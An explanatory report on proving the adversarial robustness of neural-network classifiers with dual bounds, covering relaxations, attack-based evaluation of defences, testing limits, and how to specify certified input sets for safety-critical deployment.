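# Robustness certificates from dual bounds, and their use before machine learning is deployed in safety-critical industries

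## What a robustness certificate says

A robustness certificate is a mathematical proof that a trained classifier gives the same, correct answer for every input within a stated distance of a given input. Engineers seek such proofs mainly for classifiers in safety-critical systems, such as the part of an autonomous car that recognises traffic signs. Such a component, or module, has fixed weights (the numbers set during training) and does one job inside a larger system. One efficient way to certify a module is to compute a dual bound, a number that cannot exceed the module's worst result over all the inputs the claim covers. If the bound is greater than zero for every wrong answer the module could give, the module is certified for those inputs.

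### Scores, margins and balls

An image classifier takes an image as a list of pixel values and returns one score per class. It assigns the image to the class with the highest score. Suppose a traffic-sign classifier is given an image of a stop sign and returns 7.1 for "stop", 6.5 for "yield" and 4.0 for "speed limit". The margin for a wrong class is the score of the correct class minus the score of that wrong class, so the margins are 0.6 for "yield" and 3.1 for "speed limit". The classification is correct as long as every margin is positive.

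A small change to the image can turn a margin negative. An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, usually on purpose, so that the module misclassifies it. According to NIST (2025), the US standards agency, researchers demonstrated adversarial examples against the linear classifiers in spam filters in 2004, and Szegedy and colleagues, who coined the term, later showed that deep networks for images have the same weakness. A tutorial by Locus Lab, a research group that develops certification methods, reports that the widely used image network ResNet18 classifies the small photographs of the CIFAR10 collection with 95% accuracy. An attack that shifts each colour value by at most 8/255 of its range, too little for the eye to notice, reduces the accuracy to 0%.

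A proof of robustness requires a numerical definition of "slightly". The ball of radius ε around an input x is the set of all inputs within distance ε of x. Its shape depends on the norm used to measure distance. In the maximum norm, the distance between two images is the largest change in any single pixel value, so the ball is a box in which each pixel value can change by up to ε independently of the others. The Euclidean norm measures straight-line distance and gives a round ball. A certificate is meaningful only if it specifies both the norm and the radius.

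The claim to prove is then a statement about a minimum. Write f(x′) for the scores at an input x′. For each wrong class, the worst-case margin is the smallest value the margin takes anywhere in the ball, and the certificate has to establish that

min over all x′ in the ball of [ f_correct(x′) − f_wrong(x′) ] > 0.

A module with ten classes needs nine such minimisations for each input. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, combine them into one equivalent minimisation over both the inputs and the wrong classes. Either approach requires checking only a few minimum values instead of infinitely many inputs.

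The correct class is known for test images but not in operation, where the best one can do is run the same computation with the predicted class in its place. Wong and Kolter (2018) point out in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope* that if the result is positive, no input in the ball gets a different answer, so the input cannot be an adversarial example of that size, but the network may still be wrong about every input in the ball.

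### The linear case

For a linear classifier, the minimum margin has an exact formula. For example, if w = (2, −1), the margin w·x is 2x₁ − x₂, which equals 1.5 at x = (1, 0.5). If each coordinate can move by up to ε = 0.3, the margin falls most when x₁ decreases by 0.3, which reduces the margin by 0.6, and x₂ increases by 0.3, which reduces it by another 0.3. The margin at the resulting point, (0.7, 0.8), is 0.6. No point in the ball has a smaller margin, because each coordinate has already moved as far as it can in the direction that lowers the margin.

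The margin fell by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, 0.3 × (2 + 1) = 0.9. In general, the worst-case margin is the margin at x minus ε times that sum, here 1.5 − 3ε. It stays positive while ε is below 0.5. At ε = 0.5, the point (0.5, 1) lies in the ball and has a margin of zero. *A Dual Approach to Scalable Verification of Deep Networks* (Dvijotham, Stanforth and colleagues, 2018) gives the matching formula for straight-line distance, which replaces the 3 with the Euclidean length of w, √5 or about 2.24. The classifier then withstands any radius below about 0.67. Radii in different norms are therefore not comparable, even for the same classifier.

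### Why a deep network has no such formula

A deep network is a stack of layers. Each layer computes weighted sums of the previous layer's values and applies a simple nonlinear function to each sum, most often the ReLU, max(0, z). A ReLU neuron is either active, and passes its input on unchanged, or inactive, and outputs zero. If we knew which neurons were active throughout the ball and which were inactive, the network would be linear there and the formula above would apply. But some neurons may be unstable, meaning that their input can be negative at some points of the ball and positive at others. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) observe in *Reluplex*, a paper on one of the first dedicated verification programs, that n ReLU neurons have up to 2ⁿ patterns of active and inactive states, which is a 91-digit number for n = 300.

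A cleverer method than going through the patterns one by one may exist for many networks, but probably not for all of them. Katz and colleagues showed that the exact question is NP-complete. It belongs to a large family of problems for which nobody has found an algorithm whose running time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, and such an algorithm for one of them would solve them all. The argument builds a network out of a logic puzzle called 3-SAT. The puzzle gives a list of clauses, each naming three conditions on true-or-false variables, and asks whether some assignment of the variables meets at least one condition in every clause. Feed the network 1 for true and 0 for false. A single ReLU then handles a clause with conditions q₁, q₂ and q₃:

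1 − max(0, 1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃)

equals 1 if at least one condition holds and 0 if none does. A last neuron adds up the n clause values. Its output can reach n only if the puzzle has a solution, so a fast way to decide what the network can output would be a fast way to solve every such puzzle.

The original proof set no limit on how many digits a violating input might need, and its treatment of inputs between 0 and 1 did not quite work. Sälzer and Lange found and fixed both gaps in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (2022), and showed that the problem stays NP-hard for networks with a single hidden layer and a single output. Results in *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) show that the problem is NP-complete even when the input is one number between 0 and 1 and every layer is four neurons wide. These results concern the search for a violating input. A certificate instead proves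 that no such input exists, and *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) shows that this complementary problem is coNP-complete.

*Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) proves that even approximating the maximum output of a ReLU network within any multiplicative factor is NP-hard. So unless P = NP, no fast method can guarantee for every network that its bound is within a fixed factor of the true maximum. A fast method can still always give a valid bound, but how close that bound is has to be determined case by case.

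These results describe the worst case, and the difficulty of real instances varies enormously. Sälzer and Lange also showed that the problem takes only polynomial time when the number of ReLU neurons stays below a fixed limit, which suggests that the difficulty comes from the neurons that can switch on or off within the ball. Few neurons tend to switch within a small ball. Katz and colleagues tested networks with 300 ReLU neurons each, built as a prototype for an aircraft collision-avoidance system. For one input, proving robustness took 6 seconds at a radius of 0.01 and 14,560 seconds (about four hours) at 0.1.

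### Relaxation and weak duality

When the exact minimum takes too long to compute, a lower bound on it may still be practical to compute. The first step is to form a relaxation, an easier problem that allows everything the real network can do and more. For an unstable neuron whose input lies between −1 and 1, the usual relaxation permits every input-output pair in the triangle with corners (−1, 0), (0, 0) and (1, 1). When the input is 0, for example, the real neuron outputs 0, but the relaxation permits any output from 0 to 0.5. Because the triangle contains the true ReLU curve, the relaxed problem's minimum cannot be above the true one. It can be well below, because the relaxed neurons may take combinations of values that no actual input produces.

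If every ReLU is replaced by a triangle and the ball is a box, the constraints all have straight edges and the task becomes a linear program, which minimises a weighted sum of variables subject to linear inequalities. Computers can solve linear programs in polynomial time. Relaxing the network as a whole could give a tighter result but, as *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) notes, finding the tightest possible relaxation is no easier than solving the original problem. Most methods therefore relax each neuron separately and accept a looser bound.

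The second step is duality. Every linear program that asks for a minimum has a companion, its dual, that asks for a maximum, and weak duality is the theorem that any admissible solution of the dual gives a number at or below the minimum. The linear example shows why. The ball imposes x₁ ≥ 0.7, x₁ ≤ 1.3 and x₂ ≤ 0.8. Multiply the first inequality by 2, turn the third around into −x₂ ≥ −0.8, and add:

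2x₁ − x₂ ≥ 1.4 − 0.8 = 0.6.

The left side is the margin, so the margin is at least 0.6 everywhere in the ball. The multipliers, 2 and 1, are a solution of the dual. We can also multiply x₁ ≥ 0.7 by 2.5, −x₁ ≥ −1.3 by 0.5, and −x₂ ≥ −0.8 by 1. Adding the results gives 2x₁ − x₂ ≥ 1.75 − 0.65 − 0.8 = 0.3. This bound is half as large, but it is valid and positive, so it also proves robustness. With multipliers 3, 1 and 1, the bound drops to 0, which is still valid but doesn't prove robustness.

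Bad multipliers can thus loosen a bound but never make it false. This makes the dual convenient for certification, because one doesn't have to solve the linear program to optimality. Dvijotham and colleagues stress that one can stop their procedure at any time and still have a valid bound, and Wong and Kolter obtain usable multipliers for a deep network from a single backward pass through a slightly modified copy of it.

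Testing supplies a limit from the other side. An attack is a search for an input in the ball with as low a margin as possible, usually by many small steps in the direction that raises the module's error. Whatever input it turns up, the minimum over the ball cannot be higher than the margin there. Together these facts give the chain on which dual certificates rest:

**dual bound ≤ relaxed minimum ≤ true worst-case margin ≤ margin of any input an attack finds.**

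### Proved, refuted or undecided

If the dual bound is positive for every wrong class, the true worst-case margins are positive too, and the certificate is complete. If an attack finds a point in the ball that the module misclassifies, the claim is false and no certificate can exist at that radius. If the bound is zero or negative for some wrong class and no attack has succeeded, the question remains open. The module may be robust and the bound too loose, or the attack may have missed an adversarial example.

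A small example from Locus Lab shows all three cases. The group trained a network with one hidden layer of 100 neurons to separate twelve points in the plane, and it classified them all correctly. They then drew a square of allowed perturbations around each point. The relaxed linear program certified eight of the twelve points. In three of the other four cases, the boundary between the classes visibly cuts through the square, so an adversarial example exists. The twelfth square lies entirely on the correct side of the boundary, but its bound was still negative, so the program could not certify it. A plot can settle such a case in two dimensions but not for an image with thousands of pixel values, where the undecided zone can be wide. Salman and colleagues used more than 22 CPU-years to solve the best neuron-by-neuron relaxation exactly for networks on two standard image collections. The smallest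 radius at which an attack succeeded was consistently 1.5 to 5 times the largest radius they could certify.

The bound has to be strictly positive because a margin of zero is a tie, and a tie may go to the wrong class. Under the rule in Bollig's lecture notes, *Verification of Neural Networks* (2026), the lowest-numbered of the tied classes wins, so the outcome depends on the order of the labels. The survey *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2020) accordingly defines the property with a strict inequality. The Locus Lab tutorial is inconsistent on this point, since its text requires a positive value but its code also accepts zero.

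A verifier, the program that does the proving, is sound if it never declares a false property proved. It is complete if, given enough time, it either proves the property or finds a counterexample. Methods that rely on a dual bound alone are sound but incomplete, since they can fail to prove a true property. Complete verifiers take longer because they split the problem into cases, and *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) puts the worst-case running time at exponential. Soundness covers only the verdict "holds". Liu and colleagues warn that an incomplete verifier may report "violated" for a true property because it overestimates the set of possible outputs. Anyone who receives a "violated" verdict from such a verifier should ask for the offending input and run it through the real module.

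A certificate covers one input and its ball. To describe a module as a whole, researchers report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the module classifies correctly and that also have a certificate at a stated radius. In the twelve-point example, ordinary accuracy is 100% and certified accuracy is 8 out of 12, or 67%. The true share of robust points is 9 out of 12, so the loose bound left one robust point uncertified. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, Wong and Kolter trained a network with a guaranteed error below 5.8% against any change of up to 0.1 per pixel, which is a certified accuracy above 94%. An undecided input counts as a failure, so with a sound verifier certified accuracy can understate a module's robustness on the test set but not overstate it. Accuracy under attack can overstate robustness but not understate it, so certified accuracy can't be higher than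 accuracy under attack at the same radius. The attack on ResNet18 left an accuracy of 0% at 8/255, so the network's certified accuracy at that radius is also 0%.

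## Why tests and simulated attacks are not enough before deployment

The argument for requiring a proof of robustness before deployment is that a module in a safety-critical system is acceptable only if it fails very rarely, and other evidence can't show that it does. Simulated attacks that don't make the module fail are not enough, and neither is any feasible amount of random testing. The evidence that normally supplements testing for software, such as code coverage, means little for a neural network. These claims about evidence are well supported, but whether they justify requiring a proof depends on what disturbs the module's inputs and what else protects the system.

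### Defences that later attacks broke

Researchers would publish a defence that withstood every known attack, and others would soon publish an attack that broke it. Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples*, proposed certificates to end this arms race. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, explain that defending is harder than attacking because a defender must show that no attack can work, and one successful attack is enough to disprove that.

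Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine claimed robustness against an attacker who knows the whole network, but none came with a proof. Seven seemed robust only because they masked gradients. Most attacks change the input in small steps that follow the gradient, the direction in which the error rises fastest. If a defence rounds every pixel value before classification, a slight change to a pixel usually doesn't change the rounded image. The gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere and the attack stalls, even though adversarial examples still exist. Athalye and colleagues got around such preprocessing by applying it when classifying but ignoring it when computing the gradient. Where a defence altered the input at random, they averaged the gradient over many random draws. Accuracy under attack fell to between 0%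 and 9% for six of the seven defences, and to 55% for the other.

The other two defences trained the network on adversarial examples. For one of them, by Madry and colleagues, accuracy under attack stayed at 47% on CIFAR10. Eight years later Jung and Szyller (2026), in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, measured 49% for a ResNet18 trained by the same method. So an estimate from attacks can be about right. But confidence in this one comes from years of attempts to break the method, and a company with a new defence has no such record.

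Athalye and colleagues listed five warning signs of masked gradients, such as a one-step attack doing better than a many-step one. Other researchers began to treat the absence of these signs as proof that a defence was sound. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) showed in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that the list misses some cases, so it is not a reliable shortcut.

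Several evaluations from 2026 found the same kind of error in recent defences:

- CLIPure cleans an image by running a small optimisation before classifying it. An attack has to take into account how each step of that optimisation depends on the input. *TARO* (2026) points out that a default setting in the programming library PyTorch drops this dependence, and that restoring it breaks the defence completely.
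- Diffusion purification adds noise to an image and removes it with a generative model. The first evaluation used approximate gradients because exact ones needed too much memory. Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, computed exact gradients by recalculating intermediate steps instead of storing them all.
- A "dummy class" defence gives each real class a decoy and counts a decoy answer as the real class. Standard attacks push the image into the decoy and stop there. Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)*, pushed down the scores of the real class and its decoy together.
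- Compressing an image or adding noise to it is a cheap way to disrupt an attack. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tested both on 60 pages from web shops, first with an attack that ignored the filter and then with one adapted to it.

| Defence | Re-evaluated in | Accuracy under the earlier attack | Accuracy under the adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPure, two versions | *TARO* | 91.1% and 88.0% | 0.0% and 0.0% |
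| Diffusion purification | Du and colleagues | 70.6% | 42.8% |
| Dummy classes | Yu and colleagues | 58.6% | 29.5% |
| Image compression | *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* | 40.0% | 8.3% |
| Added noise | *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* | 39.6% | 12.1% |

A better attack could also lower any figure in the last column that is still above zero. Some developers now acknowledge this. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) reports 76.6% accuracy for a new defence under a standard set of attacks, but does not present the number as a worst-case bound. Attacks are also getting easier to develop. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that agents using language models from early 2025 could break 13% to 21% of real published defences without human help.

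Accuracy under attack is also an average, so it can hide inputs that are much easier to attack than the rest. Jung and Szyller looked for such inputs by planting "canaries", training images they had deliberately mislabeled. After training, they tried to restore the right answer with a small perturbation. In a network trained by Madry's method, this worked on 91% of the canaries that the network had learned to mislabel, while an ordinary attack succeeded on 37% of normal images. Jung and Szyller chose the canaries to be fragile, so 91% is not a failure rate for normal inputs, but the usual figures did not reveal the weakness.

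They ran the same audit on networks with certificates. In one network, trained with the kind of bounds this report describes, the average certified radius was 0.046 for normal images and 0.009 for canaries, and about 5% of the canaries had a radius of zero. No attack succeeded inside a positive certified radius. The small radii showed that the certificates were weak for the canaries.

### How much random testing can show

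Random testing tries to measure how often a module fails in normal use. Suppose it fails at a constant rate of λ times per hour. The chance of seeing no failure in n hours is then e^(−λn). After n hours without a failure, the 95% upper limit on λ is the rate at which this chance is exactly 5%:

e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ = ln 20 / n ≈ 3/n.

To show a rate below one failure in a billion hours, testers need 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years.

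In 1993 the NASA engineers Butler and Finelli made a similar calculation for the kind of software that controls aircraft, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. Their target was a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ in a ten-hour mission, which is ten times stricter than 10⁻⁹ per hour. At that rate, the average wait for a single failure would be 1.14 million years with one unit on test, and still 114 years with 10,000 units running at the same time.

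They also considered whether testers could fix each fault as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. For six experimental programs, they calculated that finding just the last fault that had to be removed would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years. Extrapolation is even harder to justify for a neural network, because retraining after a failure can change its behaviour on every input. The count of failure-free hours then has to restart.

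Running a classifier much faster than images arrive in operation would shorten the test, but someone would still have to supply images that represent real operating conditions and know the right answer for each. If a camera delivers ten images per second, 3 billion hours amount to about 10¹⁴ images. A thousand machines that each classify 10,000 images per second would get through them in four months. Butler and Finelli noted that, for ordinary software, checking whether an output is correct often takes longer than producing it.

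The problem arises only when the target failure rate is very low. For a target of one failure in 10,000 hours, 30,000 failure-free hours are enough, and ten copies of the module could complete them in about four months. An engineer deciding whether testing is enough should therefore start with the failure rate that the whole system can tolerate from the module.

### Code coverage and traceability

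Ordinary software has the same statistical problem. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) noted that rigorous demonstrations of reliability "are not usually supplied" for software in the most critical roles. Engineers rely instead on evidence about how they built the program. They trace each piece of code to a written requirement and measure structural coverage, the share of the code that the tests have executed. If a program contains the instruction "if altitude is below 500 feet, sound the alarm", full coverage requires tests both above and below 500 feet. Code that no test reaches points to a missing test or to a function that no requirement calls for.

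Neither kind of evidence carries over to a neural network. A single test can achieve 100% coverage because every input exercises every neuron to some degree, as Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, of Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*. The program that runs a network performs the same multiplications and additions for an image of a stop sign as for one of a blank wall. Even if the ReLU is written as a branch, one image normally makes some neurons positive and others negative, so both sides of the branch run.

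The closest equivalent to the branches of an ordinary program is a network's pattern of active and inactive neurons, and there are far too many possible patterns for any test campaign to cover. Traceability fails because the weights have no human-readable meaning. An auditor can trace a line of code to the requirement it serves, but can't usefully do the same for one weight among millions.

A certificate partly fills this gap. No one can trace the requirement "small changes to the image must not change the answer" to particular weights, but a verifier can check it against all the weights at once. *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components*, a NASA report by Agogino, Brat and colleagues (2024), lists formal methods among the relevant evidence for learned components in aircraft. It also lists evidence about the data, the measured performance and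 the final implementation, but doesn't specify how much evidence is enough.

### When the worst case is the right measure

In a security setting, an opponent deliberately looks for inputs that make the module fail, even if they are rare in normal use. Robustness should therefore be measured by the worst case rather than by an average over random inputs. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) follow a long-standing principle of cryptography and recommend assuming that the opponent knows everything about the defence except small secrets that are easy to replace, such as fresh random numbers. They also doubt that every security scenario in the literature is realistic. For example, attackers may have little financial reason to make self-driving cars misread road signs.

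In a safety setting, disturbances come from dirt, weather, wear and sensor noise, which are not aimed at a model's weak points. To see how much this matters, suppose a linear classifier has 3,072 inputs, the number of colour values in a CIFAR10 image, and every weight has the same size w. An opponent who can change each value by ε can lower the margin by 3,072 × εw by moving every value in the harmful direction. If each value instead moves up or down by ε at random, most of the changes cancel out, and the margin typically shifts by only √3072 × εw, or about 55 × εw. A module that withstands random noise of a given size can therefore still fail against an opponent limited to changes of the same size.

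Carlini and colleagues nevertheless consider worst-case analysis useful even when there is no attacker. If a system fails one time in a billion, a million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure. If a determined attacker can't make the system fail, random events are unlikely to do so either. A proof strengthens this argument, because a property that holds for every input in a set holds regardless of how often each input occurs.

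A module can fail the worst-case standard and still be safe enough, and meeting the standard lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs. *VanillaBench* (2026) reports that the most robust image classifiers available score 4.6 to 15.1 percentage points lower on undisturbed images than typical models trained only for accuracy. These robust models rely on adversarial training, but networks trained for certification also lose accuracy. If nobody attacks the system, the module makes more errors on ordinary inputs in return for protection against inputs that may never occur. This trade makes sense if a single failure is intolerable and nobody knows how often harmful disturbances arise. If engineers know a sensor's noise well and can tolerate occasional errors, they should measure the failure rate directly.

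### Objections to requiring a proof

**A certificate does not provide a failure rate.** In operation, a module will receive inputs that engineers did not certify in advance. Suppose it has a certificate for every one of 10,000 test images. By the same reasoning as before, this shows with 95% confidence that at most about 3 in 10,000 new images from the same source would lack one. That bound is far above one in a billion, and it holds only if the test images resemble those in operation. A certificate does extend each test from a single point to a whole ball of inputs. It removes one cause of failure for those inputs, but the safety case still needs an estimate of the others.

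Conventional software is approved without a full proof, but it comes with traceability and meaningful coverage. A neural network has neither, so it needs other evidence in their place, and requiring that evidence is not a double standard. The evidence need not always be a proof of robustness. The NASA report's mixed list of evidence is easier to defend than a universal requirement for proof.

Other parts of a system sometimes catch a neural network's errors. Collins Aerospace chose a network that recommends cruising altitudes as a trial for certification because a pilot always decides whether to follow the advice. Requiring a proof of robustness there would be hard to justify. But a person can't check the network's output if the system has to react within a fraction of a second.

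Redundant modules are a less reliable safeguard than they appear. If two modules each fail once in 30,000 hours and their failures are independent, they fail in the same hour about once in 900 million hours. Butler and Finelli argue that nobody can assume this independence for separately written programs, and that experiments can't establish it at such low rates, because testers would have to wait too long for joint failures. Independence is especially doubtful for neural networks, since adversarial examples made for one network often fool another. Burns and Littlewood, in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Multi-Version, Diverse Real-Time Systems*, still favour two different channels, but they base their argument on one channel being highly reliable, so that nobody has to measure how closely the failures are linked. For a classifier, that channel could be a simple conventional check. Europe's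 aviation regulator does not relax its demands on a learned component just because the component is part of a larger system.

Proofs are not available for the modules people want to use. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) concludes that no current defence combines large scale, provable guarantees and practical robustness. Strictly requiring proofs would therefore exclude many large networks from critical roles. Some engineers would accept that. Johnson and Butler argued in *Design for Validation* that life-critical computers in general need formal verification, and that it is feasible only if engineers design the system with verification in mind. For a classifier, this could mean a smaller network, training aimed at certification, or a less critical role. Whether certification is worth the loss of accuracy depends on the system, because a certified module that makes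 more ordinary mistakes can be more dangerous than an uncertified one.

**Accidents come from unfamiliar conditions, not from tiny changes to pixels.** This objection carries the most weight for systems without an opponent. A proof that no change of up to 8/255 per colour value alters the answer does not cover fog, a damaged sign or a type of vehicle missing from the training data. Carlini and colleagues call threat models based on such small changes "highly limited", but defend them on the ground that a module which fails under small changes will almost certainly fail under more realistic ones too. Robustness to small changes is therefore necessary for safety on the road but does not guarantee it. A certificate can be more useful if its set of inputs is chosen to match the hazard, for example every level of brightness between dusk and noon instead of every independent change to the pixels.

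## Choosing which inputs the certificate must cover

Before a verifier can start, someone has to specify the set of inputs the proof will cover. If the set is too small, it leaves out disturbances the module will meet in operation. If it is too large, it includes inputs that never occur, and the proof may fail because of one of them.

### Norm and radius

The maximum norm suits disturbances that affect the whole image, such as sensor noise. Under a Euclidean norm limit, a few pixels can change a lot if the others hardly change. Engineers can also limit only the number of changed pixels and let each take any permitted value, which suits dead pixels or a small sticker.

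A certificate in one norm implies a certificate in another, but often at a radius too small to be useful. The Euclidean ball of radius ε lies inside the maximum-norm box of radius ε, so a maximum-norm certificate at 8/255 also covers every Euclidean change up to 8/255. A Euclidean certificate would need a radius of √3072 × 8/255, or about 1.74, to cover the whole box of radius 8/255 around a CIFAR10 image, which has 3,072 values.

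Limits on the number of changed pixels need their own methods. Many verifiers take a box as input, with a separate range for each pixel, but the smallest box around all images with two changed pixels lets every pixel take any value, because any pixel could be one of the two. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen (2025), in *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of ℓ0 Attacks*, show that, in the worst case, changing t pixels lowers a linear function by exactly the sum of the t largest reductions that single pixels can cause. For example, if the margin is 4 and four pixels can lower it by at most 2, 1.5, 1 and 0.5, changing only two of them leaves a margin of at least 4 − 3.5 = 0.5. The box lets all four change, so its bound is 4 − 5 = −1, which doesn't prove robustness. Building the sum rule into an existing complete verifier sped it up by a factor of 1.24 to 7.07 on its hardest benchmarks.

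The radius should come from a measurement where possible, because reasoning about single pixels can make it too small. Suppose a camera adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each of 3,072 values. The noise on any one value exceeds 3σ in magnitude only 0.27% of the time, but in a typical image about eight values exceed it, and only one noisy image in 4,000 lies entirely inside a ball of radius 3σ. With a radius of 5σ, all but about one noisy image in 570 lie inside.

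*veriFIRE* (Refaeli, Swisa and colleagues, 2026) describes a project by the manufacturer Elbit Systems and the Hebrew University to verify a network that detects wildfires in infrared images taken from aircraft. The project based its limits on optical blur on production tolerances, which determine how much the blur can vary between sensors. The lowest fire intensity in the property is one that the network already detected well enough in simulation, so someone still has to decide whether missing a fainter fire is acceptable.

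An attacker's budget is harder to justify. A radius such as 8/255 stands for changes that people don't notice. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, looked for a real system whose attackers would need to make undetectable changes and found no compelling example.

### Value limits, preprocessing and the label

If pixel values must lie between 0 and 1, a pixel at 0.98 can rise by at most 0.02, however large ε is. Restricting the ball to this range removes impossible images, which can raise the worst-case margin but never lower it.

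Units are a common source of error. Many networks expect pixel values that have had a mean subtracted and then been divided by a standard deviation. If the standard deviation is 0.25, a radius of 8/255 (0.031) becomes 0.125 in the network's units. An engineer who enters 0.031 instead gets a valid proof, but only for changes of up to 2/255. Scoring conventions also vary. In *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks*, an example from the software company MathWorks, the networks choose the class with the lowest score, so the code multiplies the last layer by −1. MathWorks also tells users to rescale the weights and inputs, because different versions of these networks use different units.

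Disturbances enter at the camera, but the network may receive the image only after resizing or filtering. A sharpening filter that computes 3b − a − c from a pixel b and its neighbours a and c can turn a change of ε in each into a change of 5ε, although averaging neighbouring pixels can't enlarge a maximum-norm change. The safest approach is to have the verifier treat the preprocessing as the network's first layer, and to define the ball of allowed disturbances in the camera's units.

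The property must also specify which answer the network has to give. Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026), in *Certified geometric robustness*, require the true class to keep the highest score. The documentation of DNNV, a verification toolkit, requires only that the network gives the same answer as it does for the original input. The two properties are equivalent for an image that the network classifies correctly. If the network misclassifies the original image, the first property is already false, but the second may still be provable. Suppose 9,700 of 10,000 test images have a certificate that the network's answer doesn't change, and the network misclassifies 282 of those 9,700. The certified accuracy is 94.2%, but a supplier could truthfully advertise that 97% of the images have a certificate.

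### Writing the property for a verifier

A verifier usually reads the network from one file, in the ONNX format, and the property from another, in a language called VNN-LIB. Daggitt (2025), in *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard*, announced version 2.0 on 14 December 2025. The property file, or query, describes a counterexample: which inputs are allowed, and which outputs would count as a failure. Take a toy sign classifier that receives two pixel values, 1 and 0.5, and returns scores for "stop", "yield" and "speed limit", in that order. For a radius of 0.3 and the correct answer "stop", the main part of the query is:

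```
(declare-network signs
  (declare-input  X real [1,2])
  (declare-output Y real [1,3]))

(assert (>= X[0,0] 0.7))
(assert (<= X[0,0] 1.0))
(assert (>= X[0,1] 0.2))
(assert (<= X[0,1] 0.8))

(assert (or (>= Y[0,1] Y[0,0])
            (>= Y[0,2] Y[0,0])))
```

The first four assertions describe the ball. The first pixel's upper bound is 1.0 instead of 1.3 because pixel values cannot exceed 1.0. The last assertion is true if "yield" or "speed limit" scores at least as high as "stop", so a tie counts as a failure. If some input satisfies all the assertions, the query is satisfiable and the module is not robust. If the verifier proves that no such input exists, the query is unsatisfiable and the module is certified.

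Because the file describes a failure, a mistake in it can make a bad module look robust. If the file has "and" in place of "or", an input satisfies the query only when both wrong classes score at least as high as "stop", so a module that only ever confuses "stop" with "yield" would pass. If a typing error puts a lower limit above the matching upper limit, no input satisfies the query and every network passes. Two quick checks catch these errors. The original image should satisfy the input assertions, and a set of scores in which only one wrong class beats "stop" should satisfy the output assertion.

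Version 1.0 of VNN-LIB had no formal grammar, and Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) report in *VNN-LIB 2.0* that verifiers ended up accepting incompatible variants of it. It also couldn't specify the type of number. In version 2.0, the word "real" allows the verifier to assume exact arithmetic, although the deployed software rounds its results. Anyone who uses it in a query therefore accepts that the proof may not hold for the software. The declaration doesn't identify a particular network file, so anyone who archives a certificate should keep the exact file with it and record the versions of the query and network formats. At the 2026 verification competition, every benchmark in the main track had a version 2.0 query, though tools fell back on version 1.0 when they met something they didn't recognise, as Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of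 Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*.

### What a small ball leaves out

A module that calls every image a stop sign has an unchanged-answer certificate at every radius. Real classifiers can also give the same wrong answer for every image within a radius. In *Breaking certified defenses*, Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020) produced natural-looking images that a certified classifier mislabels but still certifies. These certificates are correct, since they guarantee only that no image within the radius gets a different answer. On CIFAR10, the average certified radius was larger for these images than for unmodified ones at all four settings tested, for example 0.65 against 0.47. On ImageNet, which has larger photographs, it was smaller at two of three settings. These certificates came from a statistical method, but a dual bound computed for the predicted class has the same limitation.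 An operator should not take a certificate issued in operation as a sign that the label is right.

Many changes that look harmless to people lie far outside any useful ball. Gilmer and colleagues give the example of shifting an image by one pixel. In the extreme case of black and white stripes one pixel wide, the shift inverts every pixel. A maximum-norm ball large enough to contain the shifted image contains every possible image, so no certificate could cover it.

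Gilmer and colleagues also argue that attackers have easier options than computing a subtle pattern. To make a car miss a stop sign, an attacker can cover the sign with stickers, put a bag over it or knock it over. Cars have to cope with missing signs anyway, because wind blows signs down. They therefore doubt that making a classifier more robust to tiny changes is worthwhile if it then does worse on unaltered signs.

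*Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023) defends norm balls as a useful model of an attacker, in theory and in practice. But an attacker who is free to use a sticker can produce an input outside the ball, so this defence doesn't resolve the objection about road signs. Certifying a different set of inputs addresses it more directly.

### Certificates for lighting, rotation, camera movement and blur

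Lighting is the simplest case. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (2025) models a change in contrast and brightness by replacing each pixel value p with ψp + φ, using the same ψ and φ for the whole image. The set of inputs then has two dimensions, however many pixels there are. The linear example from the first section, where the margin 2x₁ − x₂ was 1.5, shows the benefit. Adding δ to both values changes the margin by 2δ − δ = δ, so if we ignore the limits on the values, the margin stays positive until both have fallen by 1.5. If the two values can change independently, the margin can reach zero at a radius of 0.5.

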